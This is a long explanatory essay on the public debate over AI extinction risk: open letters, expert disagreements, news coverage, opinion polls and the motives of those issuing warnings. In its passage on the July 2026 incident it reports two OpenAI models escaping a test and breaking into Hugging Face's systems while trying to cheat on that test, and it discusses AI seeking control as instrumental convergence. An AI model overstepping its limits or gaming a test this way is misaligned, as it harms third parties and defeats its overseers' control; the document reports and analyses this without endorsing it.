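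Nate Soares, who heads an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, thought the wording far too soft. He objected that "address emerging risks" could refer either to today's hacking incidents or to machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. A vaguer letter attracts more signatories, but readers learn less from each signature about what the signer believes.

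People who sign a detailed open letter don't necessarily agree with all of it. One early signatory of the 2023 pause letter told Struckman and Kupiec that they hadn't read the whole letter and didn't accept everything in it.

### Why Hinton, Bengio and Russell are worried

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the extinction statement of May 2023, endorsed the 2024 letter and signed the 2025 statement, so adding up the signatures on these texts would count each of them three times. Some less famous people also signed more than one text, including Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, who signed the letters of 2024 and July 2026.

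Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. Until shortly before that, he had thought general AI was decades away. He changed his mind partly because thousands of copies of a digital system can each learn something different and share it almost at once, while people have to teach each other slowly through language. He also expects AI systems to seek control because it helps with almost any other goal, a tendency known as instrumental convergence.

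Bengio puts more emphasis on unsolved scientific problems. In the press release for the 2025 statement, Bengio said that AI could surpass most people at most mental tasks within a few years, and that researchers must first work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio also thinks the public should have more say.

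In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that engineers usually build AI by giving a machine an objective and letting it find the best way to achieve it. If the objective leaves out something people care about, he argues, a more capable machine will do more damage. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to ask, and to let people switch them off. He described the 2025 statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology whose own developers say it might cause extinction. This argument puts the burden of proof on the companies, and people can accept it without having an estimate of p(doom).

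### Why LeCun, Ng, Narayanan and Kapoor are not

LeCun thinks people who are alarmed about AI confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He argues that people want status and power because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine will have such drives only if someone builds them in. He also expects large language models, which learn mainly from text, to fall well short of human-level intelligence because they understand the physical world poorly and cannot plan well. He expects their successors to have objectives with built-in guardrails, which engineers will improve over time, as they improved jet engines.

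The point about dominance doesn't fully answer Russell or Hinton, who worry about machines that seek control as a means to some other goal. The jet engine comparison depends on early failures being small enough to learn from. The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to sustain broad doubts about language models' reasoning, though they provide little evidence of how well these models understand the physical world.

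In 2015, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng meant that the fear was premature, since nobody had yet landed on the planet. Ng's later argument has held up better. In 2023, Ng said that AI was more likely to help humanity survive pandemics and climate change than to end it, and that exaggerated fears could lead to rules that stifle open-source software. On this view, slowing AI down would lead to more deaths.

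In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for treating AI as a normal but important technology, like electricity. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption by firms and governments. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and banks to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to learn and to keep people in control. They would rather make society resilient, for instance by strengthening computer security, than restrict who may build powerful models, because they think restrictions concentrate power and create single points of failure.

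The Hugging Face incident counts against one part of this argument, because one of the two models was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release, so slow adoption offered no protection against it. The July 2026 signatories have a similar fear, since a laboratory can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. But the incident also supports another part of the argument, because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, before OpenAI had linked the intrusion to its own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of resilience.

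Others have made the point about single points of failure in a letter defending models that anyone can download. Willison reports that 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed the letter, which is dated four days before "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI signed it later. Sceptics can also collect signatures from individuals. In July 2023, BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, published a letter calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it, almost exactly as many as had signed the employees' letter by August 2026.

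### Scholars who put present harms first

Other critics are alarmed instead by what AI companies are already doing. Days after the pause letter appeared in March 2023, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, including Margaret Mitchell, published a reply. They wrote that the harms come from companies exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and label what their systems produce. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds makes the machines seem responsible instead of the people who build them.

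Many AI ethics researchers agreed. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), virtually all critics of the 2023 letters said they did not adequately address current problems. Some, including Meredith Whittaker, noted that several prominent signatories ran AI companies and could have paused development themselves. *Time* reported the related complaint that talk of an apocalyptic future distracts people from harms the companies are causing now.

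The objection is strongest when the two concerns compete for the same money, laws or attention. It is weaker against the 2024 letter, whose signatories listed inequality and misinformation alongside extinction and asked for protections that would help anyone exposing these risks. People outside academia also worry about present-day harms. In December 2025, Paoli (2025) reported in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* that Amazon staff were warning of "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth". About as many people signed that letter as signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, but they were a small fraction of Amazon's workforce of well over a million.

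## News coverage and the warnings of September 2026

Most people hear about open letters and resignations through the news, where journalists decide whom to quote and which danger to put first. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large studies of how people discuss AI are still scarce. Existing studies suggest that, at least until late 2024, human extinction was a minor subject in AI news. In September 2026, unusually, it was the main subject for a few weeks.

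### How much of the news is about extinction

The widest count comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers English-language articles that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers managed to download 42,853 articles, and a language model picked out 16,312 that described some harm from AI. Of these, 50.6% mentioned a risk to society, such as job losses or election deception, and 32.9% mentioned a legal or rights problem, such as discrimination. Only 7.2% mentioned an existential risk, a category that included loss of control and misaligned goals.

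That comes to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of everything the team downloaded. An article counted if it mentioned the risk at all, so a story about chatbots at school could count because of one sentence about Hinton. The figure is rough because paywalls and dead links kept the team from reading most of the articles it had found, and about 15% of the language model's labels were plainly wrong when the team compared them with human coders' labels on 1,060 harms.

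*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of 12,385 articles from six countries by the same three researchers, found that 20% of American articles about harms mentioned "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The two results are compatible, though the numbers look very different, because that category includes unreliable chatbots as well as machines that wipe out humanity. Right-leaning American outlets tended to use the theme for extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about weak guardrails and systems that don't work well. In the 27-country study, too, existential risk appeared more often in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

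*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, also found more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures, and a cautious tone. Business news is more positive. Researchers read and coded 498 articles about AI in Danish companies for Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), and rated 47% as positive and 32% as neutral. People who followed AI mainly through business news would have had little reason to expect the events of September 2026.

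### Who gets quoted

Companies have long had a large influence on AI news. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* covers eight months of reporting by six British outlets before ChatGPT arrived. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. Academics made up around 17% of the sources, according to Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*. In a Tech Policy Press analysis of *The New York Times* from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The British and American studies measured different things, so they don't show whether the industry's share has grown.

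*Disappointment or hype?* found that coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The analysis in Tech Policy Press also found that the newspaper tended to cast experts from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians, which makes the companies' view seem normal. Many of the starkest warnings also come from inside the industry, so a reporter who relies on the laboratories will pick up their fears as well as their promises, and may miss people who think both are exaggerated.

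When journalists present disagreement, readers can have trouble seeing what it is about. A September 2026 CBS News explainer, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, quotes Max Tegmark putting the chance of losing control at "way above 50%" in the next few decades if the AI race continues unrestrained. It also quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who says today's systems are "nowhere near" general human ability, and Darrell West of Brookings, who thinks matching people in all areas will take years, if not decades. They disagree about how soon superintelligence might arrive, but neither Mitchell's remark nor West's contradicts Tegmark's estimate, which covers several decades and assumes that nobody slows the race.

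An article that quotes one worried scientist and one unworried one also doesn't show how many others agree with each. Readers could reasonably conclude that the field is evenly split, or that nobody knows anything.

### From a hacked company to a White House accord

Warnings about losing control of AI used to be about machines that nobody had built, but reporters had a real case to describe after two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Anthropic then disclosed a similar incident of its own, according to Business Today (2026). Anthropic also reported several cases of people using its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons, though it lacked the evidence to show that they planned an attack.

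The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that a model can break through its limits while pursuing a goal its testers gave it. It's much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, since the models were trying to cheat on a test, and the company they attacked contained them. Still, the incident made the general fear of AI easier to picture, and politicians were already acting on it. On 3 September, five days before the first of the month's famous warnings, Senator Bernie Sanders issued a statement on a planned bill to ban superintelligence.

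On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a thread on X. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

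By the next afternoon, members of both parties in Congress were also voicing alarm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes the Democratic senator Chris Murphy as saying companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". The Republican Ted Cruz, a strong advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

That weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. According to Business Today, he warned that AI agents could take over the internet within six months and set out a three-step plan for companies and governments. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman also endorsed the position. Within a week of Coxon's accusation that two companies were behaving irresponsibly, their chief executives largely agreed about the industry's pace, which they could do without accepting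 the charge against their own companies.

Others in power dismissed the warnings. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said a slowdown would not happen. President Trump told Huang in a call that the fears were a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and argued that slowing down would only help rivals such as China. In one of Business Today's own headlines, however, the "hoax" was the backlash against data centres, which suggests how quickly the two disputes were merging. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, argued that companies with dangerous unreleased models should slow down on their own and not ask the government to intervene.

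On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Trump described it as a "constitution" under which the companies would police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. People following the news that month heard the president call the danger a hoax and then saw him celebrate an agreement to manage it.

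### How a 10% estimate sounded outside the laboratories

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's resignation post had more than 110 million views, and Axios elsewhere gave 142 million views on X. These figures overstate how many people read the post, because X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen. One person can add several views, and many will have scrolled past without reading. Even so, hardly any previous statement about AI risk can have reached so many people so fast.

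Hubinger's estimate was similar to those of Hinton and Amodei, both known for warning about AI. But Hubinger's was specifically for the death of everyone within ten years, and it came from someone still working at a company building the technology. Many newcomers to the debate were learning for the first time that people in such jobs talk this way.

Axios attributes the shock to AI labs and the public understanding the same number differently. Inside a lab, a 10% chance of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't yet know how to make it safe.

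The comparison is unfair in one way, because engineers can base a failure rate for aircraft on millions of flights, while Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement with no past cases behind it. But the public's reaction doesn't rest on a misunderstanding. Someone too uncertain to put the chance of disaster below 10% has given a good reason to be careful, just as Boeing would if it said it didn't really know how safe its planes were.

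Hubinger's estimate is not typical of experts. It is more than twice the median that LEAP experts gave, even assuming rapid progress, for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, and it concerns a far worse outcome in less than half the time. He may still be right, and he sees things at Anthropic that most of the panel does not. But a story that reported only his number left out how far it is from the typical expert's.

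Everyday experience of AI makes the warnings harder to believe. Axios contrasts a manager who uses AI as a better search engine, and can't see what the fuss is about, with an Anthropic employee who spends all day with models the public won't get for weeks. The manager hears from people like that employee that the technology is both astonishing and deadly, but the version on the office computer is neither. Some of the reporting was also confusing. Business Today said that the risks are "certain if not contained" and, in the next paragraph, that nobody knows whether AI could kill us.

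### Did the warnings make people more afraid?

From 13 to 15 September, the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, 63% in all. Landymore (2026) covered the same poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The poll can't support that headline, because Public First asked about risk, not terror, and a single poll can't show that opinion has changed.

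Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll described by The Pulse of NH found that only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%).

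One needs an earlier figure to say that fear rose, and two surveys are obvious candidates. Yahoo and YouGov found in October 2025 that 53% of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction.

| Poll | When | Answer counted | Share |
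|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo and YouGov | October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico and Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
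| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

By choosing which rows to compare, a writer could show that fear more than doubled over the summer, rose by ten points in a year or fell by twenty. The two polls from before September differ by 26 points, so differences in wording and sampling can easily be larger than any effect of the warnings. "Moderate risk" is an especially vague answer, since one person may mean 2% and another 40%.

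The same problem affects polls on what people want done. Public First offered a choice between pausing and carrying on, and 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

### One question, asked since 2023

A better test is to follow a single question over time. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, it put the question to more than 20,000 people, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That November, YouGov (2023) found 43%. MarketingProfs reports that the figure was down to 36% by the end of 2024, though it was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Concern rose between March and June 2025, according to YouGov (2025), more than a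 year before Coxon resigned.

The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023, the most famous warning about AI up to then, came out between the first two readings. Half a year later, Americans were no more concerned than before. They may have been more worried for a few weeks and then calmed down, but two readings can't show that. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) did find a jump that year in the share of people who named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. But ChatGPT had also appeared since the previous British reading, so it and the statement are both possible causes.

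YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their change alone would raise the national figure by about five points, to around 50%. That would still be well below the 73% that Quinnipiac found with a different question.

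The split by ideology is hard to explain by the warnings alone, since conservatives could read Coxon's thread too. It's also hard to explain simply by what people's newspapers wrote about, because right-leaning outlets mentioned extinction more in the 2022–2024 articles. People may have been taking their cue from politicians instead. Sanders was calling for a ban while Trump talked about a hoax, and Pew's June survey had already shown opinion starting to divide along these lines. But party cues can't fully explain people's fears either, because in the Public First poll, Trump and Harris voters were equally likely (17%) to think AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

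The Quinnipiac University Poll also repeated its March question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March, 55% said more harm, compared with 53% after the warnings. This is the closest thing to a clean comparison before and after September, and it shows no effect. The warnings could still have changed views about extinction, because someone can become convinced that AI may kill everybody in ten years and still find it useful in daily life.

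The September polls also show that people can take a warning seriously without trusting the speaker. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet only 26% of those in the Public First poll thought that AI leaders' warnings about existential risk were a marketing stunt, as Landymore notes. These views are compatible, since someone who thinks executives are reckless can easily believe that they are building something dangerous.

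### What else was happening

Public opinion of AI was already becoming more negative, so a jump in YouGov's figure between August and late September would not show that the warnings caused it. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, before Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. But Pew Research Center's (2026) yearly series shows that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI had barely changed since 2023, so the apparent shift depends partly on the survey question.

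The Hugging Face incident gave Coxon's claims some of their force, and people who read about the two together could not have said afterwards which had frightened them. Without the incident, the warnings might have had little effect, just as a neighbour's talk about burglars is more alarming after a break-in on the street. If so, it makes little sense to ask how much of the fear each one caused, because neither would have had the same effect alone.

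The November midterm elections gave politicians a reason to talk about AI and voters a reason to treat it as a party matter. But results from other countries suggest that the election was not the main cause of the high September figures. Public First asked its question on the same days in Britain, Germany, Spain, France and Canada, which had no midterms. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, puts the share who saw at least a moderate risk in those countries at 55% to 65%. These figures also have no earlier reading to compare them with, so they show that the worry was widespread but not that it was new.

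Data centres are the remaining complication. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones, according to The Pulse of NH, and by September the companies knew how quickly the issue had turned people against them. Residents who are angry about a data centre's effect on their power bills may give pollsters the gloomiest answer to any question about AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues instead that dislike of data centres and fear of extinction are separate kinds of opposition. A pollster could check by asking the same people about both. If one general dislike lies behind both, the people who most oppose data centres should also be the most likely to expect extinction, even if they have never heard of Coxon.

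More frequent polling would only partly show what changed public opinion. The Public First interviews began on 13 September, just as Amodei's essay added a chief executive's warning to those of two researchers. A daily poll might show the week in which opinion moved, but accusations, an essay, endorsements and denials all came that same week.

### Meta's AI chief joins in

The warnings continued after the companies signed the accord. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The following Sunday Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would do much to determine people's future. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement in 2023.

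According to Common Dreams, Wang warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and rejected a "handover" of society to machines. Wang thought a good future was possible, but probably only if the whole industry left its "default path". Sanders and the Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of the post but pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down, or that the government should require it to.

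Common Dreams, a progressive outlet, wrote that "experts and laymen alike" agreed it was beyond imprudent to rush ahead. But the same article quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology.

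## What people gain or lose by warning about AI

Many of the people who warned about AI in autumn 2026 ran an AI company, owned shares in one or had just left one, and critics asked what they stood to gain. Andrew Ng had already listed several possibilities in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Companies can frighten governments into burdening their competitors, and founders can impress investors, because a technology that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Fear also attracts attention and creates work for firms that help others comply with new rules. Ng has also seen people become more extreme after receiving praise for mild warnings.

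Stories like these are easy to make up and can explain almost anything after the fact. They are more useful if each one leads to a prediction that could turn out to be false.

| Possible motive | What we should see if it drives the warnings |
|---|---|
| Promoting products or shares | Executives warn most when they need investors, and stop if warnings scare investors off |
| Regulatory capture (shaping rules to serve the industry over the public) | Companies ask for rules that hurt rivals more than themselves, and fight other rules |
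| Distraction from present harms | Companies talk about extinction instead of the harms they already cause |
| Status or philanthropic funding | People who receive neither are seldom alarmed |
| Sincere belief | People said the same before they had money at stake, say it in private, and accept losses for it |

One person can have several of these motives at once.

### Who warns and who reassures

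Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collects what technology executives had said about extinction up to late 2024. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could cause it. Among the heads of the largest technology firms, only Elon Musk had said so explicitly. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it "overhyped". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI companies use, compared AI to a microwave oven.

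If warnings helped to sell AI in general, Huang would be expected to give the most, since Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. But warnings may still help young laboratories, which have to persuade investors that something they haven't built yet will change the world, while Amazon has to reassure customers about what it sells today. That difference would explain the pattern in the quotations. Sincere belief would also explain it, because people who expect AI to be enormously powerful are the most likely to start a company to build it.

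Changes over time separate the two explanations better. Sam Altman made his remark about the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI was formally founded. In November 2023, with OpenAI famous and growing fast, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In a September 2024 essay about AI's future, the only specific downside he mentioned was disruption to jobs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also became more optimistic in public, publishing 14,000 words that October on how well things could go. Both men were raising more money than ever, so the promotion theory predicts that they would have become more alarming. Obsolete suggests that investors, lawyers and regulators had made it riskier to speak frankly. Altman may also have changed his mind.

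Even early warnings about AI can be self-interested. Altman was already setting up OpenAI in June 2015, when he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, by contrast, dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. The 2016 research dealt with practical ways that machine-learning systems can go wrong, so it is good evidence that he was interested in safety early, but weaker evidence that he already feared extinction.

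The journalist at Obsolete also asked an employee of one leading laboratory whether the founders meant what they said. The employee had discussed it privately with "basically everyone relevant" and said the concern was usually genuine. This is one anonymous person's account of colleagues, but it offers some evidence of what they believe privately, which public statements can't provide.

The contrast between laboratories and technology giants has since weakened. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), executives at Microsoft joined those at OpenAI and SpaceX in echoing Amodei's call that September, and Alexandr Wang of Meta followed in November. Huang did not join them. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice on the pace of development: "Run as fast as you can." A slowdown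 would probably mean fewer chip sales.

A story about Zuckerberg counts against the distraction theory. In 2014 he invited Musk to a meeting, hoping Musk would tone down his warnings about AI, according to a book by the reporter Cade Metz that Obsolete cites. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. He evidently expected talk of catastrophe to draw regulators' attention to his company rather than away from it.

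Amodei also warns about nearer dangers. In 2025 he predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). In making such a prediction, he also tells investors how much work the product can do. The main risks Amodei (2026) lists in *We Must Pace the Frontier* are loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He does not list the exploited workers and taken data that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors wrote about in 2023. His choice of harms may be sincere and still suit an AI company better than theirs would. Researchers have run experiments to test whether warnings about extinction make audiences care less about present harms.

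### Do AI companies want regulation?

After Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the economist George Stigler had answered this fifty years earlier, when he argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. A large company can easily afford a $10 million licence that would bankrupt a start-up, so the large company may lobby for it. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now big enough to encourage regulation, control what it looks like, and so prevent competition.

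The best evidence beyond anecdote comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all, the reverse of Stigler's scenario. Experts said in 15 interviews that companies influence policy by steering the agenda, and they mentioned direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in ten.

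Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to policy that goes against the public interest, so a rule that suits a company isn't capture if it also serves the public. The researchers also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, since many come from companies and investors who would rather avoid regulation. Seventeen interviews are too few to measure how common any of this is, and the researchers found some of their experts through people they already knew. The interviews also took place well before the present round of lobbying.

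AI companies' conduct in 2024 fits what the experts feared. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have imposed binding safety rules on the largest AI developers. According to Obsolete, Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought it hard, and the governor vetoed it. Their opposition suggests that they weren't seeking strict rules to keep newcomers out, though they may have been waiting for a bill that suited them better.

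Anthropic has been more willing to accept rules. Amodei campaigned in 2025 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he responds to the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or spending.

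Those exemptions are hard to reconcile with Stigler's scenario, in which the aim is to keep out small newcomers. But a threshold doesn't protect a rival nearly as large as Anthropic, or one that gives its models away. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* notes that makers of cheaper open-source models are winning business from Anthropic, which could benefit if a pause slowed them too.

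Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more, but this doesn't help much in judging motives, because a company that sincerely thought a precaution necessary would also adopt it first and then ask everyone else to follow.

A better test would be a rule that does more harm to Anthropic than to its rivals. Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improving AI might be one. Anthropic would lose ground if the law made the leading companies wait while others caught up, but it would keep its place if everyone had to slow down equally. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a joke about the second outcome, that Amodei wants to slow his competitors "enough for Anthropic to stay ahead".

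### Money for safety work, and money against it

Much of the work on AI safety outside companies depends on a few donors. One of the largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for the AI Impacts survey. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. Redwood was one of two organizations that OpenAI brought in to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

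People whose salaries depend on a danger have a reason to keep finding it. But funding probably does more to explain who can afford to warn full time, and how loudly, than why so many researchers see some risk. If money were the main source of alarm, researchers outside this network should show little alarm. Yet in the AI Impacts survey, even researchers who had hardly thought about the subject had the same median answer as everyone else, 5%, and few of them can have depended on safety grants.

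The money may also discourage some kinds of alarm. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Safety groups will have to compete for it with causes such as global health and animal welfare, but even 1% would be $400 million a year. Stan observes that this ties independent scrutiny of AI companies to their valuations. A safety group that frightened investors badly enough might therefore reduce its own future income.

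Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112 billion at the price of the November share offering. The remaining 20% would then be worth $28 billion, an average of $4 billion per founder. The pledge reduces what they personally gain from a high share price, but they would still gain a lot. It also gives them an unselfish reason to want a high price, because the charitable gift grows with it.

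Donors also fund the pro-AI side. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future, a political group that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave it $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. The group had announced that the couple would give another $25 million, but in June Brockman told staff that he had no plans to, and that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become.

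Brockman says he gave the money in a personal capacity, and OpenAI says no outside political group represents its views. Some employees saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation. In July, a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival organization, the Guardrails Alliance.

AI company staff have less obvious reasons to reassure the public or say nothing. Many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, and a frightening post before then could cost them money. Confidentiality agreements stopped Mrinank Sharma from giving details of the pressures he had seen at the company. Silence from insiders is therefore weak evidence that they see nothing wrong.

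### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can hold them to it. A costly signal is a statement or act that is costly for someone who doesn't mean it and less costly for someone who does. If a donor gives $25 million to a political group and expects to earn back more than that through friendlier laws, the gift is an investment. It is good evidence of which laws the donor wants but poor evidence of how dangerous the donor thinks AI is.

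Suppose a speaker is equally likely to be sincere, meaning that they believe the warning, or insincere. Imagine 100 speakers of each kind. If 80% of sincere speakers and 40% of insincere ones would warn, we hear 80 sincere warnings and 40 insincere ones. A given warning then has an 80 in 120 chance, or 67%, of being sincere.

Now suppose that warning means giving up a job or a lot of money. Fewer people will do it, perhaps 50 of 100 sincere speakers and 5 of 100 insincere ones. The chance that a warning is sincere then rises to 50 out of 55, or 91%.

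The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is how many times more probable the warning is from a sincere speaker than from an insincere one:

- For the cheap warning, it is 80% ÷ 40% = 2.
- For the costly warning, it is 50% ÷ 5% = 10.

Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 1 if the speaker loses little by giving the warning, and 10 to 1 if the speaker loses a lot. A more suspicious listener, who starts at a 20% chance of sincerity (odds of 1 to 4), would end at 33% in the first case and 71% in the second. Two people who start with different odds can therefore reason correctly from the same warning and still disagree about how likely the speaker is to be sincere.

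All these percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Still, they illustrate why not making a sacrifice is only weak evidence of insincerity. When warning requires a sacrifice, 50 sincere people and 95 insincere ones stay silent, so silence lowers the chance that someone is sincere only from 50% to 34%.

Reassurance works the same way. Suppose 95% of chip executives who think AI is safe would say so in public, and 80% of those with private fears would say the same. Hearing one of them say it would then raise the chance that he means it from 50% to just 54%. Huang may well believe what he says, but his saying it is weak evidence that he does. We would learn much more from a chip executive who called for a slowdown, or from a safety researcher who announced that the danger had passed and gave up a grant.

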